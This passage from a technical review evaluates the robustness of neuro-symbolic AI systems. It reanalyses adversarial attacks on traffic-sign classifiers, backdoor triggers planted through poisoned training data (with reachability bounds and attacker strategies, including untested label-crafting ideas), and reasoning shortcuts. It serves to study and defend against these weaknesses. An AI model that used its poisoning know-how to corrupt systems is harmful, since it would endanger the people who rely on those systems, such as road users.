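| PGD and clean images, with rules | 98.5% | 65.75% | 56.0% |

Rules alone lowered accuracy under PGD from 25.5% to 19.9%, and Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues conclude that symbolic logic is not enough. This makes sense because a network trained only on clean images learns to make its attributes agree on clean images. An attack can still shift the shared features so that the attributes agree on the wrong sign.

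Their main claim is that rules and adversarial training work well together. They compare the 56.0% in the last row with the 38.65% of PGD training alone, a gain of 17.35 points. But the network trained only on PGD images classifies just 4.5% of clean images correctly, far below its accuracy under attack. That should be impossible if the attack works properly. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so every clean image the network gets wrong already counts as a successful attack, and accuracy under the best attack can't exceed 4.5%.

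The baseline or its evaluation must therefore be flawed. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues suggest that strong attacks during training distorted how the similar network with 7.0% clean accuracy represents clean images. That might explain the low clean accuracy, but not why many of the errors on clean images disappeared under attack. The network may have learned to recognize signs from the perturbations themselves, or a setting may have differed between the clean and attacked tests.

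Adversarial training does not normally produce results like this. In the KEMLP experiments, an adversarially trained network without any rules reached 93.7% accuracy on clean images and 71.8% under attack at the same budget. It had a different architecture and only had to distinguish 12 signs, so the numbers are not directly comparable with NeuroShield's. Still, they show that a working baseline on the same kind of images can score well above 38.65%, and possibly above 56.0%.

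The rows with FGSM training give a better estimate because their baselines work on clean images. The fair baseline is the network trained on both FGSM and clean images, since the version with rules was trained on both too. Compared with that network, the rules raised accuracy from 46.7% to 63.1% under FGSM and from 34.1% to 42.68% under PGD. The 8.6-point gain under PGD, the stronger attack, is still worthwhile but is about half the headline figure.

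The difference between the FGSM and PGD results is also a reason for caution, because a network can learn to make FGSM's single step misleading without becoming harder to fool. A version of NeuroShield trained on FGSM images with a budget of 0.5 scored 74% under FGSM but only 25% under PGD. Shafiee Sarvestani and colleagues report only these two attacks and adapted neither to this defence. An adaptive attack would use knowledge of the trained network, for example by trying several starting points and loss functions to get around misleading gradients. If someone later used the attribute outputs to flag inconsistent answers, the attack would also have to change the predicted sign and its attributes together.

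The paper also compares NeuroShield with LNL-MoEx, a vision transformer with a purely neural defence. The stronger of two LNL-MoEx versions scored 77.8% under FGSM and 59.4% under PGD, both higher than NeuroShield's best results at the standard budget. NeuroShield's advantage is that it uses a smaller network and much less training. Since LNL-MoEx was tested with budgets as large as 1, it isn't clear that the two sets of scores are comparable.

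NeuroShield adds attribute outputs as well as rules. These outputs give the network extra supervision by telling it which signs share a shape or a colour, which could improve the shared features even without a penalty for broken rules. The results for CARE's baselines suggest that this effect can be substantial, since learning the attributes without any rules raised certified accuracy at radius 2 from 22.8% to 34.0% on animals, although the gain on words was under four points. Isolating the joint loss's contribution would require training NeuroShield's network without that loss, on the same clean and attacked images and with the same attribute outputs and ordinary attribute labels, and first checking that it still recognizes clean signs.

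## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The attacks described so far change an image after training. Poisoned training data instead corrupts the perception network during training, so that a trigger in a later image produces a false reading. The attack leaves the rules unchanged, so its success depends on how often they fail to reject the false reading.

The main evidence is the 2026 study by Corallo and colleagues, who trained DeepProbLog systems and neural baselines on the same poisoned data. Each input contains one image, which the attacker can alter. In three of the four tasks, the system also receives a second item as a symbol, which the attacker can't alter. One of these tasks is to add the digit in the image to a known digit, and another is to multiply the two. In the third, the image shows a piece of clothing, and the rules allow only classes that suit the same season as the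 known item and a different part of the body. In the fourth task, which has no known item, the network predicts 21 concepts from a traffic scene, and the rules determine which of four actions (forward, stop, left, right) the car should take.

Corallo and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger: a small patch (BadNets), a slight warping of the image (WaNet), a faint pattern (FTrojan) and a reflection (ReFool). They poisoned 10% of the training examples, changed the labels of those examples, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Accuracy on clean images stayed between about 97% and 99% in the digit tasks, so a victim who tested only clean images would not have noticed the attack. FTrojan failed against both models on digits, and in the clothing task it often reduced accuracy on clean images so much that the victim would have noticed.

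### What a trigger can reach

In a targeted attack, every poisoned example carries the one label that the attacker wants. How often the attack can succeed depends on the reachability of that target, the largest share of inputs that one fixed false concept could send to it. Write $z$ for the concept that the network reads from the image, $c$ for the known item, and $\pi(c)$ for the share of eligible test inputs that come with that item. The reachability of a target $y_t$ is then

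$$R(y_t) = \max_{z} \sum_{c} \pi(c)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the rules derive } y_t \text{ from } z \text{ and } c].$$

The sum gives the share of inputs on which a given reading would lead to the attacker's target, and the maximum picks the reading with the largest share.

In a multiplication task where the known digits are spread evenly from 0 to 9, an attacker who wants the answer 0 only has to make the network read a 0, so reachability is 1. No two digits multiply to 13, so reachability for that answer is 0. To get 24, the network must read a 3 when the known digit is 8, a 4 when it is 6, a 6 when it is 4, or an 8 when it is 3. A trigger that always produces the same reading can use only one of these pairs, and the matching known digit turns up one time in ten, so reachability is about 0.1.

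The table shows these limits next to the measured success rates for multiplication. The two columns without FTrojan show averages calculated for this report from the results for the other three triggers.

| Target product | Reachability | DeepProbLog, all four triggers | DeepProbLog, without FTrojan | Neural baseline, without FTrojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.766 | 0.958 | 0.959 |
| 1 | 0.103 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.874 |
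| 13 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.794 |
| 24 | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.835 |
| 81 | 0.100 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.884 |

The rules made a very large difference for every target except target 0, where they made none. The published average of 0.766 for target 0 looks like some protection only because it includes the trigger that failed against both models.

In the addition task, every target has a reachability of about 0.1, since for any known digit at most one reading of the other digit gives the desired sum. Attacks on DeepProbLog never succeeded at a rate above 0.101, while the three working triggers succeeded against the neural baseline at rates between 0.840 and 0.999. Attack success also tracks reachability in the clothing task, where the rules are looser. A bag goes with everything except another bag, and the known item was a bag in about 18% of the test cases, so an attacker could get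 the answer "bag" in at most about 82% of them. With the patch trigger, the attack succeeded at a rate of 0.816. For "T-shirt", which goes with fewer items, the rate was 0.588. The neural baseline gave the attacker's answer at least 99% of the time for both targets.

Attack success varied widely between seeds. When the patch trigger targeted 13 in the multiplication task, the attack's success rate against the neural baseline averaged 0.599, with a standard deviation of 0.489. Three complete successes and two complete failures would produce almost exactly these numbers. Corallo and colleagues write that every attack on the baseline with target 13 succeeded at least 84% of the time, but their tables support this only for addition. The variation doesn't undermine the main comparison, because the success rate against DeepProbLog with target 13 was zero in every run.

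The lowest success rates also seem to include inputs whose correct answer was already the target, which the published definition excludes. FTrojan failed on the digit tasks, yet its recorded success rate for the product 0 is 0.190, which matches the share of digit pairs whose product is 0 anyway (19 out of 100). The rates for the other targets match in the same way, such as 0.038 for 24, which is the correct product of 4 pairs in 100. WaNet's rates of about 0.01 for the products 1 and 81 therefore probably mean that the attack never worked, and a rate of 0.1 for the sum 9 doesn't show whether the trigger had any effect.

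DeepProbLog's training formula helps to explain why impossible targets fail so completely. It adds up the probabilities of all the readings that give the label. If no reading gives it, the sum is zero whatever the network does, so the network can't learn anything about the trigger from that example. A simple defence, which Corallo and colleagues don't test, could therefore be to discard training examples whose label no reading could produce. This would remove every poisoned example with the product 13 and about six in ten of those with the product 24, since only four known digits can lead to 24, but none with the product 0.

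### When the limit can fail

Reachability is a guaranteed upper bound on the success rate only if the trigger always induces the same concept. Corallo and colleagues state this assumption when they define the measure, but later call reachability a sound upper bound without repeating the assumption.

An invented case shows how the limit can fail. Suppose the known digit always equals the digit in the image, so the inputs are 0 and 0, 1 and 1, and so on. A trigger that made the network read 3 as 8, 8 as 3, 4 as 6 and 6 as 4 would produce the product 24 on four of the ten inputs. Reachability is still only 0.1, because any single false reading gives 24 on at most one input.

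This requires a link between the image and the known item. If the known digit is unrelated to the image, the limit holds approximately even when the trigger's effect varies, because the perception network receives only the image, so its misreading can't depend on the known digit. The results for 24 fit this. The attack succeeded in 14%, 33%, 37% and 14% of cases when the known digit was 3, 4, 6 and 8 respectively, and never with any other digit. These shares add up to about 100%, as expected if each triggered image gets one reading regardless of the known digit. In real applications, however, context is often related to the image. For example, a map showing that a car is approaching a junction makes some signs more likely than others, so a designer who calculates reachability would have to check for such links.

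### Impossible and possible commands to a car

In the driving task, the attacker controls the whole image, so reachability is 1 if some combination of the 21 concepts leads to the target and 0 if none does. Under the rules, a car can't go forward and stop at once, so the command "forward and stop" is unreachable. The table averages the results over the four triggers, all of which worked here.

| Target command | Neural baseline | DeepProbLog |
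|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.816 | 0.846 |
| Stop | 0.837 | 0.826 |
| No action | 0.847 | 0.832 |
| Forward and stop | 0.823 | 0.000 |

DeepProbLog never gave the contradictory command, "forward and stop", and it gave the other three about as often as the neural baseline did. One of those three, "no action", is also absent from the clean data, so both systems could learn these two commands only from the attacker. The rules permit "no action", and DeepProbLog learned it, so the protection against "forward and stop" came from the rule forbidding that command and not from its rarity.

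But this protection does little to stop an attacker from causing an accident. The attacker can make the car go forward when it should stop, which requires only the valid output "forward", not a contradictory command. With the patch trigger, DeepProbLog gave that output 97% of the time.

A neural system could also get the same protection more simply if a programmer added a final check that rejects any command to both go forward and stop, or any product that isn't a multiple of the known digit. Corallo and colleagues didn't compare DeepProbLog with a baseline that had such a check. Their experiments show that enforcing rules on the output is valuable, but not whether a system has to reason through concepts to get that benefit.

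### When any wrong answer will do

An untargeted attack succeeds whenever a correct answer becomes incorrect. Corallo and colleagues relabelled each poisoned example with the next output in order, so that a sum of 13 became 14. The table gives the success rates for three triggers. (FTrojan scored zero on both digit tasks.)

| Task | BadNets, neural | BadNets, with rules | WaNet, neural | WaNet, with rules | ReFool, neural | ReFool, with rules |
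|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.984 | 0.926 | 0.556 | 0.864 | 0.820 | 0.832 |
| Multiplication | 0.798 | 0.516 | 0.833 | 0.006 | 0.912 | 0.127 |
| Clothing | 0.997 | 0.783 | 0.983 | 0.738 | 0.976 | 0.763 |
| Driving | 0.946 | 0.957 | 0.441 | 0.429 | 0.832 | 0.815 |

Most of these attacks succeed. Addition is the clearest case, because the rule that limited a targeted attacker to about one input in ten offers almost no protection here. If the trigger makes the network read a 5 as a 6, the sum goes up by one and is still valid.

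WaNet attacks succeeded much more often against the DeepProbLog addition system than against the neural baseline, with success rates of 0.864 and 0.556. The baseline's result varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.242, but the difference is probably not due to chance. When Corallo and colleagues doubled the strength of the warping in preliminary tests on validation data, the attack's success rate rose from 0.502 to 0.858 on the baseline, but only from 0.847 to 0.881 on DeepProbLog. The two models are therefore about equally vulnerable to a strong trigger, but DeepProbLog learns a weak one more readily.

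A likely reason is that the rule makes the poisoned data easier to learn. The neural baseline has to learn a shifted answer for many combinations of image and known digit, while in DeepProbLog every poisoned example trains the system to read the next digit up. The rule lets a system learn correct digits from few examples, and it may also let it learn false ones from few examples.

Multiplication looks like an exception, with WaNet's rate falling from 0.833 to 0.006. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible outputs, which makes it hard to learn a mapping that satisfies the rules, and not to any intrinsic robustness. If the image shows a 3 and the known digit is 4, the product is 12. Adding one to the label gives 13, which no reading of the image can produce. One more than a multiple of the known digit is also a multiple of it only if the known digit is 1. So the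 network could learn from only about a tenth of the poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set.

The attack was therefore poorly suited to the rule. A supplier who knew the rule could instead add the known digit to each product, turning 12 into 16, the result the system would get if it read the 3 as a 4. Such labels would be consistent with the rule for every image digit except 9. The study did not test this attack, so the low figures for multiplication are weak evidence that the rules resist untargeted attacks.

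### The network still learns the trigger

DeepProbLog's rules do not appear to protect it by making its perception network ignore the trigger. When Corallo and colleagues plotted the encoder's internal features, the images with a trigger formed their own cluster, whether or not the attack changed the final answer. The cluster was visible with only 1% of the data poisoned, a lower share than in the neural baseline, and it became tighter as the share increased.

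A separate cluster shows that the network can tell triggered images apart, but not that it misreads them. The results for each known digit are better evidence of misreading. In the addition task with the target 0, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time when the known digit was 0, and never with any other digit. The network had learned to read triggered images as 0 almost every time. This produced the attacker's target when the known digit was 0. When the known digit was 7, it produced 7, which is usually wrong but is not the target. In the clothing task, the attack with the target "T-shirt" succeeded in over 99% of cases with each compatible item and in none with the others.

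An attack with a low average success rate can therefore still be dangerous. An attack that succeeds only when the known digit is 0 scores about 0.1 when averaged over all known digits. Reachability describes an attacker who shows the trigger at random. But an attacker who can see the known digit and choose when to show the trigger can wait for a 0 and succeed nearly every time.

The damage could also spread if somebody reused the network. A company might take the poisoned digit reader from the addition system, where the trigger produces the sum 0 in only a tenth of cases, and put it into a system that multiplies. Every triggered image would then give the product 0, even though only the rule had changed. Tests of the original system's answers would give little warning. Tests of its concepts on triggered images would reveal the problem, but the defender would have to know or guess the trigger.

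### Rules that act only during training

DeepProbLog applies its rules to every answer. The evidence on designs that instead use rules as a training penalty comes from bachelor theses that students at Delft University of Technology wrote in 2025. Andrea Agiollo, a co-author of the 2026 study, was one of their supervisors. The experiments are small, and results in the larger study varied so much between seeds that modest differences in the theses mean little.

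Becerra Merodio (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, tested the semantic loss on photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes. A patch trigger was supposed to make the network report a mustache. The rules included "a mustache implies male". This rule is broken only if there is a mustache and the person isn't male, so if the network gives these attributes probabilities $p_m$ and $p_{\text{male}}$, the probability of satisfying it is

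$$1 - p_m(1 - p_{\text{male}}).$$

Suppose the network gives a triggered picture of a woman a probability of 0.9 for "mustache" and 0.1 for "male". The rule then holds with probability 0.19, and the penalty is about 1.66. Lowering "mustache" to 0.1 raises the rule's probability to 0.91 and cuts the penalty to about 0.09. The penalty therefore works against the attacker's label, but it is only one of the terms in the loss.

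The attack succeeded on 98.8% of triggered images with the plain network and on 68.1% with 50 rules. When Becerra Merodio removed the mustache from the rules, the rate rose to 99.5%, so rules about other attributes gave no protection. The 68.1% figure somewhat overstates the protection, because it was the lowest result among nine triggers of different sizes and positions. The highest was 78.2%, and the rates were still fluctuating around 75% when training ended. All of these results come from one random seed.

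Giving the rules ten times as much weight cut the attack's success rate to 9.4%, but balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on present and absent attributes, fell from about 77% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Strong rules might have stopped the attack by making the network bad at recognizing mustaches, since a network that never reports a mustache satisfies "a mustache implies male" on every picture. An average over 40 attributes can't rule this out.

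The choice of rules also mattered in Hamar's (2025) thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, which used the warping trigger on photographs of 20 kinds of animal. The attacker's target was a creature with hooves and flippers that flies and lives in the desert. Hamar derived one set of rules from correlations between attributes and another, of about 500, from implications that held for nearly all the animals. Neither set clearly reduced the attack's success, but a set of about 300 rules did after Hamar checked them by hand and removed accidental ones. For example, if only two animals in the data eat insects, one big and one small, an automatic method can conclude both that insect-eaters are big and that they are small.

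Even the checked rules failed when Hamar poisoned a larger share of the data. The size of the effect is hard to judge because success was measured by agreement with the creature's 45 attributes, present or absent. Most animals already share many of these, so a failed attack still scores fairly high.

Results for Logic Tensor Networks depend even more on the trigger's size and placement. Guranda (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks*, trained them to add handwritten numbers and used a white square as the trigger to make the network read a 1. With one-digit numbers, a 4 × 4 pixel square in the corner of the first image succeeded 12% of the time, and a 6 × 6 pixel square succeeded 93% of the time. In the center of the image, the smaller square reached 89% and larger ones 100%. The attack never succeeded when both images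 had the trigger.

That zero doesn't show that the rules defeated the attack, because Guranda counted a success only if the network read each triggered image as a 1. The poisoned label was the sum, 2, which also fits a 0 and a 2. In one of these experiments, the system gave the attacker's sum in 45% of cases while the recorded success rate was 0%. With two-digit numbers, the measure may instead overstate the attack. Several networks scored 100% for attack success but 0.3% for clean accuracy. A network that reads every image as a 1 would also get a perfect attack score, but a victim would never deploy it. The two-digit results with a larger square in the center are more worrying, with 97% attack success and 95% clean accuracy. Guranda also used a single seed, and the text and tables disagree on some figures (those given here come from the tables).

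All of these attacks changed the labels. *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (Chiru, 2025) kept the labels correct and hid the trigger in images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack succeeded about 1% of the time on digit addition and up to about 15% on a harder task, finding the remainder when one digit is divided by another. Changing the labels as well raised the success rate on remainders to about 75% but made little difference on addition. Keeping the labels correct didn't always make the poisoning harder to notice, since clean accuracy on addition fell from 95% to about 50%.

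In the thesis *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Langeveld (2025) investigated whether a defender could detect poisoning without knowing the trigger. Langeveld calculated an upper bound on the risk that a DeepProbLog system relies on concepts with the wrong meaning. The bound generally rose after a patch attack, and Langeveld suggests using it to identify backdoors. But ordinary tuning of a clean model could also raise the bound, so a high value doesn't show that anyone tampered with the data. Because it is only an upper bound, it can also rise without any change in how the system reads its images.

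### Poisoned concept labels

Corallo and colleagues let their attacker change only the final label, such as the product or the command to the car. Many neuro-symbolic systems also train on concept labels, which directly identify what an image shows, such as a 3 or a red light. A supplier who can also falsify these could make each poisoned example fully consistent. For example, in a scene with a red light and a trigger, the supplier would change the concept label to "green light" and the command to "forward". Corallo and colleagues describe this as an untested attack that might bypass the reasoning layer.

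False concept labels can't produce impossible answers, such as the product 13 or the command "forward and stop", because reachability already assumes that the attacker can induce whichever concept works best. But several of the measured attacks fell well short of their limits, probably because the network had to learn a useful misreading from the final labels alone. With WaNet, for example, the product 81 scored only 0.010 against a limit of 0.1. False concept labels would specify the misreading directly, which might close such gaps.

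They would also make the poisoning harder to find. If only the command is false, a defender can apply the rules to the concept labels and notice that a red light doesn't lead to "forward", but an example in which both labels are false passes the same check. The semantic loss would have a similar problem. In the mustache experiment, the rule countered the attack because the label "male" was still negative for pictures of women. Had the attacker changed that label too, the network could have satisfied the rule by predicting both "male" and "mustache", and the penalty would have been as low as if it had predicted neither.

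## How skewed training data gives concepts the wrong meaning

A perception network can learn false concepts even if nobody has tampered with its data. If some combinations of concepts are missing from the training set, a wrong reading of the images may still give the right answer in every training example, in which case training does not favor the correct reading.

Suppose a digit adder is trained only on images of a 1 followed by a 3, always with the correct sum, 4. One network reads each image separately. Five readings of the two digits fit the data, and the table shows the answers the system would give under each reading for other pairs and for multiplication.

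| 1 read as | 3 read as | 1 + 3 | 1 + 1 | 3 + 3 | 1 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **1** | **3** | **4** | **2** | **6** | **3** |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong readings give the right sum because their errors cancel. In the first row, the network reads the 1 as one less than it is and the 3 as one more. These errors no longer cancel when both digits are 1s, and they usually don't when the rule changes to multiplication. Swapping the two digits still gives the right product, so multiplication would not reveal that misreading. Adding just one new kind of pair to the training data, two 1s labelled with the sum 2, would help more than adding photographs of 1s and 3s in the same order, which would not help at all. The network would then have to read a 1 as a 1, and therefore the 3 as a 3.

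### The definition and the count

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as an unintended optimum of the training objective. Let $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a system with network weights $\theta$ gives to the correct output, and $p_\theta(z \mid x)$ the probabilities it gives to the concepts. The system has learned a shortcut if

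$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \max_{\theta'} \sum_{(x,y)} \log P_{\theta'}(y \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(z \mid x) \neq p^*(z \mid x),$$

where the sums run over the training data and $p^*$ stands for the true concepts. The first condition separates a shortcut from ordinary undertraining. The system already fits its data as well as any system could, so longer training can't remove the fault.

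To count the shortcuts in a task, Marconato and colleagues consider every fixed way of misreading concepts. A map $\alpha$ takes the true concepts $g$ of an input to the concepts that the network reports, and $\beta$ is the rule that turns concepts into an output. The number of shortcuts is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big] - 1.$$

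The sum counts the maps that give the right output on all the training data, and subtracting 1 excludes the correct map. In the example above, this leaves 5 − 1 = 4 incorrect maps for the two digits in the data. The model could read the other eight digits as anything.

These are the deterministic shortcuts, in which the network always misreads a given concept in the same way. A network can also mix several of them, for example by treating a 1 as equally likely to be a 0 or a 2. In systems based on probabilistic logic, such as DeepProbLog, every shortcut is a mixture of deterministic ones if the true concepts always determine the output. In that case, removing the deterministic shortcuts also removes the mixtures.

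### Four conditions

Marconato and colleagues identify four conditions that control the count, and each corresponds to a part of the formula.

The rule $\beta$ matters because shortcuts can arise only when several combinations of concepts lead to the same output. If a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a network that confuses the two still stops the car every time. The confusion becomes dangerous if somebody reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance could mistake pedestrians for a red light and drive on.

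The training data matter because each new combination of concepts adds a constraint that $\alpha$ must satisfy. The formula depends only on whether a combination appears, not how often. In practice, a combination that appears once among thousands may have too little influence on training to rule out any $\alpha$.

Even data that contain every combination of concepts can leave the meaning of the concepts ambiguous. Suppose that the concepts are two bits, the output is 1 if they differ (exclusive or), and the data include all four pairs of bits. A network could map these pairs to pairs in 4⁴ = 256 ways. Two pairs give the output 0 and two give 1, so each pair can be read in two ways without changing the output. That makes 2⁴ = 16 successful maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. In general, if $M$ combinations produce the same output, they multiply the number of successful maps by $M^M$. Ten pairs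 of digits add up to 9, so that sum alone contributes a factor of 10¹⁰ (ten billion) if the network can read the two images jointly and without restriction.

The architecture determines which maps the network can learn. If the same network reads each bit separately, the only shortcut left in the exclusive-or task is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The training objective can also include terms besides the output loss, and these penalize some maps that give perfect outputs.

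Marconato and colleagues tested the effect of architecture on complete data for two tasks, the parity of three bits and the sum of two digits. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks until they had 30 models of each kind that fitted the data almost perfectly. When the network read all the inputs together, every model learned a shortcut for parity, and between 82.9% and 100% did so for addition. When it read each input separately, none did. (Flipping every bit, which works with two bits, changes the parity of three.)

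### What theory rules out and what it guarantees

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) brings together the theory developed since then, including an impossibility result by Yang and colleagues (2024). The result depends on their measure of knowledge complexity, which is the average number of concept combinations that the correct output rules out. With $N$ possible combinations, knowledge complexity is at most $N-1$, and it reaches this maximum only if every output in the data is consistent with exactly one combination.

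For the sum of two evenly distributed digits, knowing the correct sum leaves an average of 6.7 of the 100 digit pairs possible, so the complexity is 93.3 out of a maximum of 99. Whenever the complexity is below its maximum, some perception network has zero loss on the outputs and infinite loss on the concepts, however much data there is.

The theorem guarantees only that such a network exists, not that training will find it. The loss on the concepts is a negative logarithm, so it becomes infinite if the network gives the true concepts zero probability in even a small share of cases. The proof also allows any network, including one that processes the two images jointly.

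A result by Wang and colleagues (2023), which the same introduction reviews, shows how much a restricted network can help. Suppose that one network reads each of $k$ images separately, and that inputs showing the same digit $k$ times give a different output for each digit. Addition passes this test, since two 1s make 2 and two 3s make 6. Exclusive or fails it, since two 0s and two 1s both give 0. If a task passes, then as the error on the outputs shrinks,

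$$\text{concept error} \le O\big(\text{output error}^{1/k}\big).$$

With two digits, the bound on the digit error is proportional to the square root of the error on the sums. Ignoring the constant, a 1% error on sums would allow about a 10% error on digits. This is why the ordinary digit adder, trained on all pairs, can safely learn digits from sums. The bound does not cover combinations missing from the data.

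### An experiment with missing pairs

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested what happens when digit pairs are missing from the training data. Their task, MNIST-Half, is to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 4. They chose the training pairs so that the sums determined the meaning of the 0 but not of the other four digits. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks with five random seeds each, then tested the systems on new images of the training pairs and on pairs absent from training.

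| Test pairs | Accuracy on sums | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Same pairs as in training | at least 90% | about 43% |
| Pairs absent from training | barely above 0% | about 40% |

All three designs gave similar results. Accuracy on digits hardly changed between the two tests. The perception network misread most digits in both, but its errors cancelled out on the familiar sums and not on the new pairs. The rule of addition was correct throughout. Anyone who tested only the familiar sums would have thought the system worked.

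The systems also gave no warning. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For the familiar sums it was only 0.01 to 0.02, which is excellent. For the concepts it was about 0.70, meaning that the networks were almost certain of readings that were mostly wrong. (A fully confident network that reads 43% of single digits correctly would have an error of 0.57, so the published figure probably refers to getting both digits right.)

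This experiment shows the mechanism clearly, but it used pairs chosen to produce the problem. A driving task with photographs of real traffic is better evidence that shortcuts also arise without such a choice. Like the driving task in the backdoor experiments, it has 21 concepts and four possible actions. In the 2023 experiments of Marconato and colleagues, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 71.4% on actions but only 39.4% on concepts. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

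### Labels and additional tasks

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the driving task, this raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered its action score from 71.4% to 68.2%. The labels were part of the problem, since many scenes where a left turn was safe had the necessary concepts marked as absent.

Labels are expensive, and in the worst case a flexible network needs them for every combination of concepts. Otherwise, it can fit the labelled combinations and misidentify the concepts in the rest. A large pretrained model could supply labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models get even basic concepts wrong, which would add noise to the labels.

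Another remedy is to train one perception network on several tasks, so that its concepts must satisfy several rules. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's F1 score on digits was 0.0% after training on sums and 37.6% after training on products. Training on both raised it to 99.8%, and the other two designs also exceeded 98%.

The tasks have to complement each other, which is easy to get wrong. One example in the 2026 introduction has only two training pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. Sums and products together leave four possible readings of these digits, not just the correct one as the introduction states, because swapping the 4 and the 5 still gives 9 and 20, and swapping the 3 and the 2 still gives 5 and 6. A third task, to say whether the first digit is larger than the second, would rule out the swaps. However, each additional task needs its own labels, and there may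 be no natural set of tasks that removes every shortcut.

### Remedies without concept labels

Processing objects separately takes little extra work when the input is already split into objects, as with separate digit images. In a street scene, the system must first find the objects, which requires either hand-drawn boxes or a detector that makes mistakes of its own. Separate processing also can't replace missing data. The network in the first table processes each image separately and still has four shortcuts.

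Reconstruction adds a second network, a decoder, that has to redraw the image from the concepts and a description of the style. If the first network labels both the 1 and the 3 as a 2, the decoder lacks the information to draw the right digit, so the training loss rises. This rules out the shortcut in the third row of the first table but not the others, because a decoder can easily learn to draw a 3 whenever it receives the concept "4". Photographs of traffic are also hard for decoders to reconstruct.

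A simpler method, entropy maximization, penalizes the network unless it uses all the concepts about equally often across the data. This discourages it from reading every input as one of a few digits, but doesn't favor the correct digits over the wrong ones.

Marconato and colleagues compared these methods in 2023 on MNIST-EvenOdd, a harder version of digit addition. Its training data contain only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. A network can read even digits as odd and still get the sums right, for instance by reading 4 + 8 as 3 + 9. Every model in the table reads each image separately. In the "some labels" rows, the models use concept labels for only the digits 4 and 9.

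| Remedy | DeepProbLog, F1 on digits | Semantic loss, F1 on digits | Logic Tensor Networks, F1 on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Some labels | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Entropy and some labels | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

Without a remedy, the systems did far worse than random guessing on digits, even though they scored between 85% and 99% on sums. They had learned to read almost every digit as a different one. No remedy solved the problem alone, but combining an entropy penalty with a few digit labels worked well for two of the three designs. This is probably because the labels fix the meaning of two digits, the known sums then fix others, and the entropy penalty stops the network from ignoring the remaining digits.

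The semantic loss improved less. Marconato and colleagues suggest that this is because it predicts the sums with a separate neural layer, which can more easily get them right with poor concepts. Some remedies also did harm. Using reconstruction by itself cut the score of Logic Tensor Networks on sums from 98.1% to 76.3%.

### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found a way to get more out of a few labels. Their perception network turns each image into a point in an abstract space. The labelled examples of a concept define its prototype, which is the average of their points. The network then classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. If $f(x)$ is the image's point and $m_c$ is the prototype of concept $c$, the probability of that concept is

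$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x)-m_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert f(x)-m_{c'}\rVert^2)}.$$

An ordinary network can learn from its labelled examples and still give the unlabelled ones any meaning that satisfies the rule. A network with prototypes also compares each unlabelled image with the labelled ones, so both the rule and the image's similarity to the labelled images affect how the network learns to classify it. For example, if an image's squared distance is 1 from the prototype of a 3 and 3 from that of an 8, and no other prototypes are nearby, its probability of being a 3 is about 0.88.

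With one labelled image per digit, this method reached F1 scores on MNIST-EvenOdd of 96% for DeepProbLog, 98% for the semantic loss and 95% for Logic Tensor Networks. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also pretrained ordinary networks on the same labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies of them. With this pretraining instead of prototypes, DeepProbLog scored 55%. Prototypes mattered much less on Kand-Logic, a task with patterns of coloured shapes, where DeepProbLog scored 94% with prototypes, 91% with pretraining and 25% with neither. Most of the gain on that task therefore came from having a few labels.

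Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence of that concept. Their proof assumes that images of the same concept already form a separate cluster around one prototype. Handwritten digits and coloured shapes come close to this, but "the road is clear" can look different in every photograph. On the driving task, with 126 labelled images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score on concepts only from 8% to 16%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. (These scores are much lower than those in the 2023 experiments, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

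The method also depends on labelled examples of nearly every concept. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score fell from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled example, and to 42% when two had none.

### Reporting uncertainty instead of removing the shortcut

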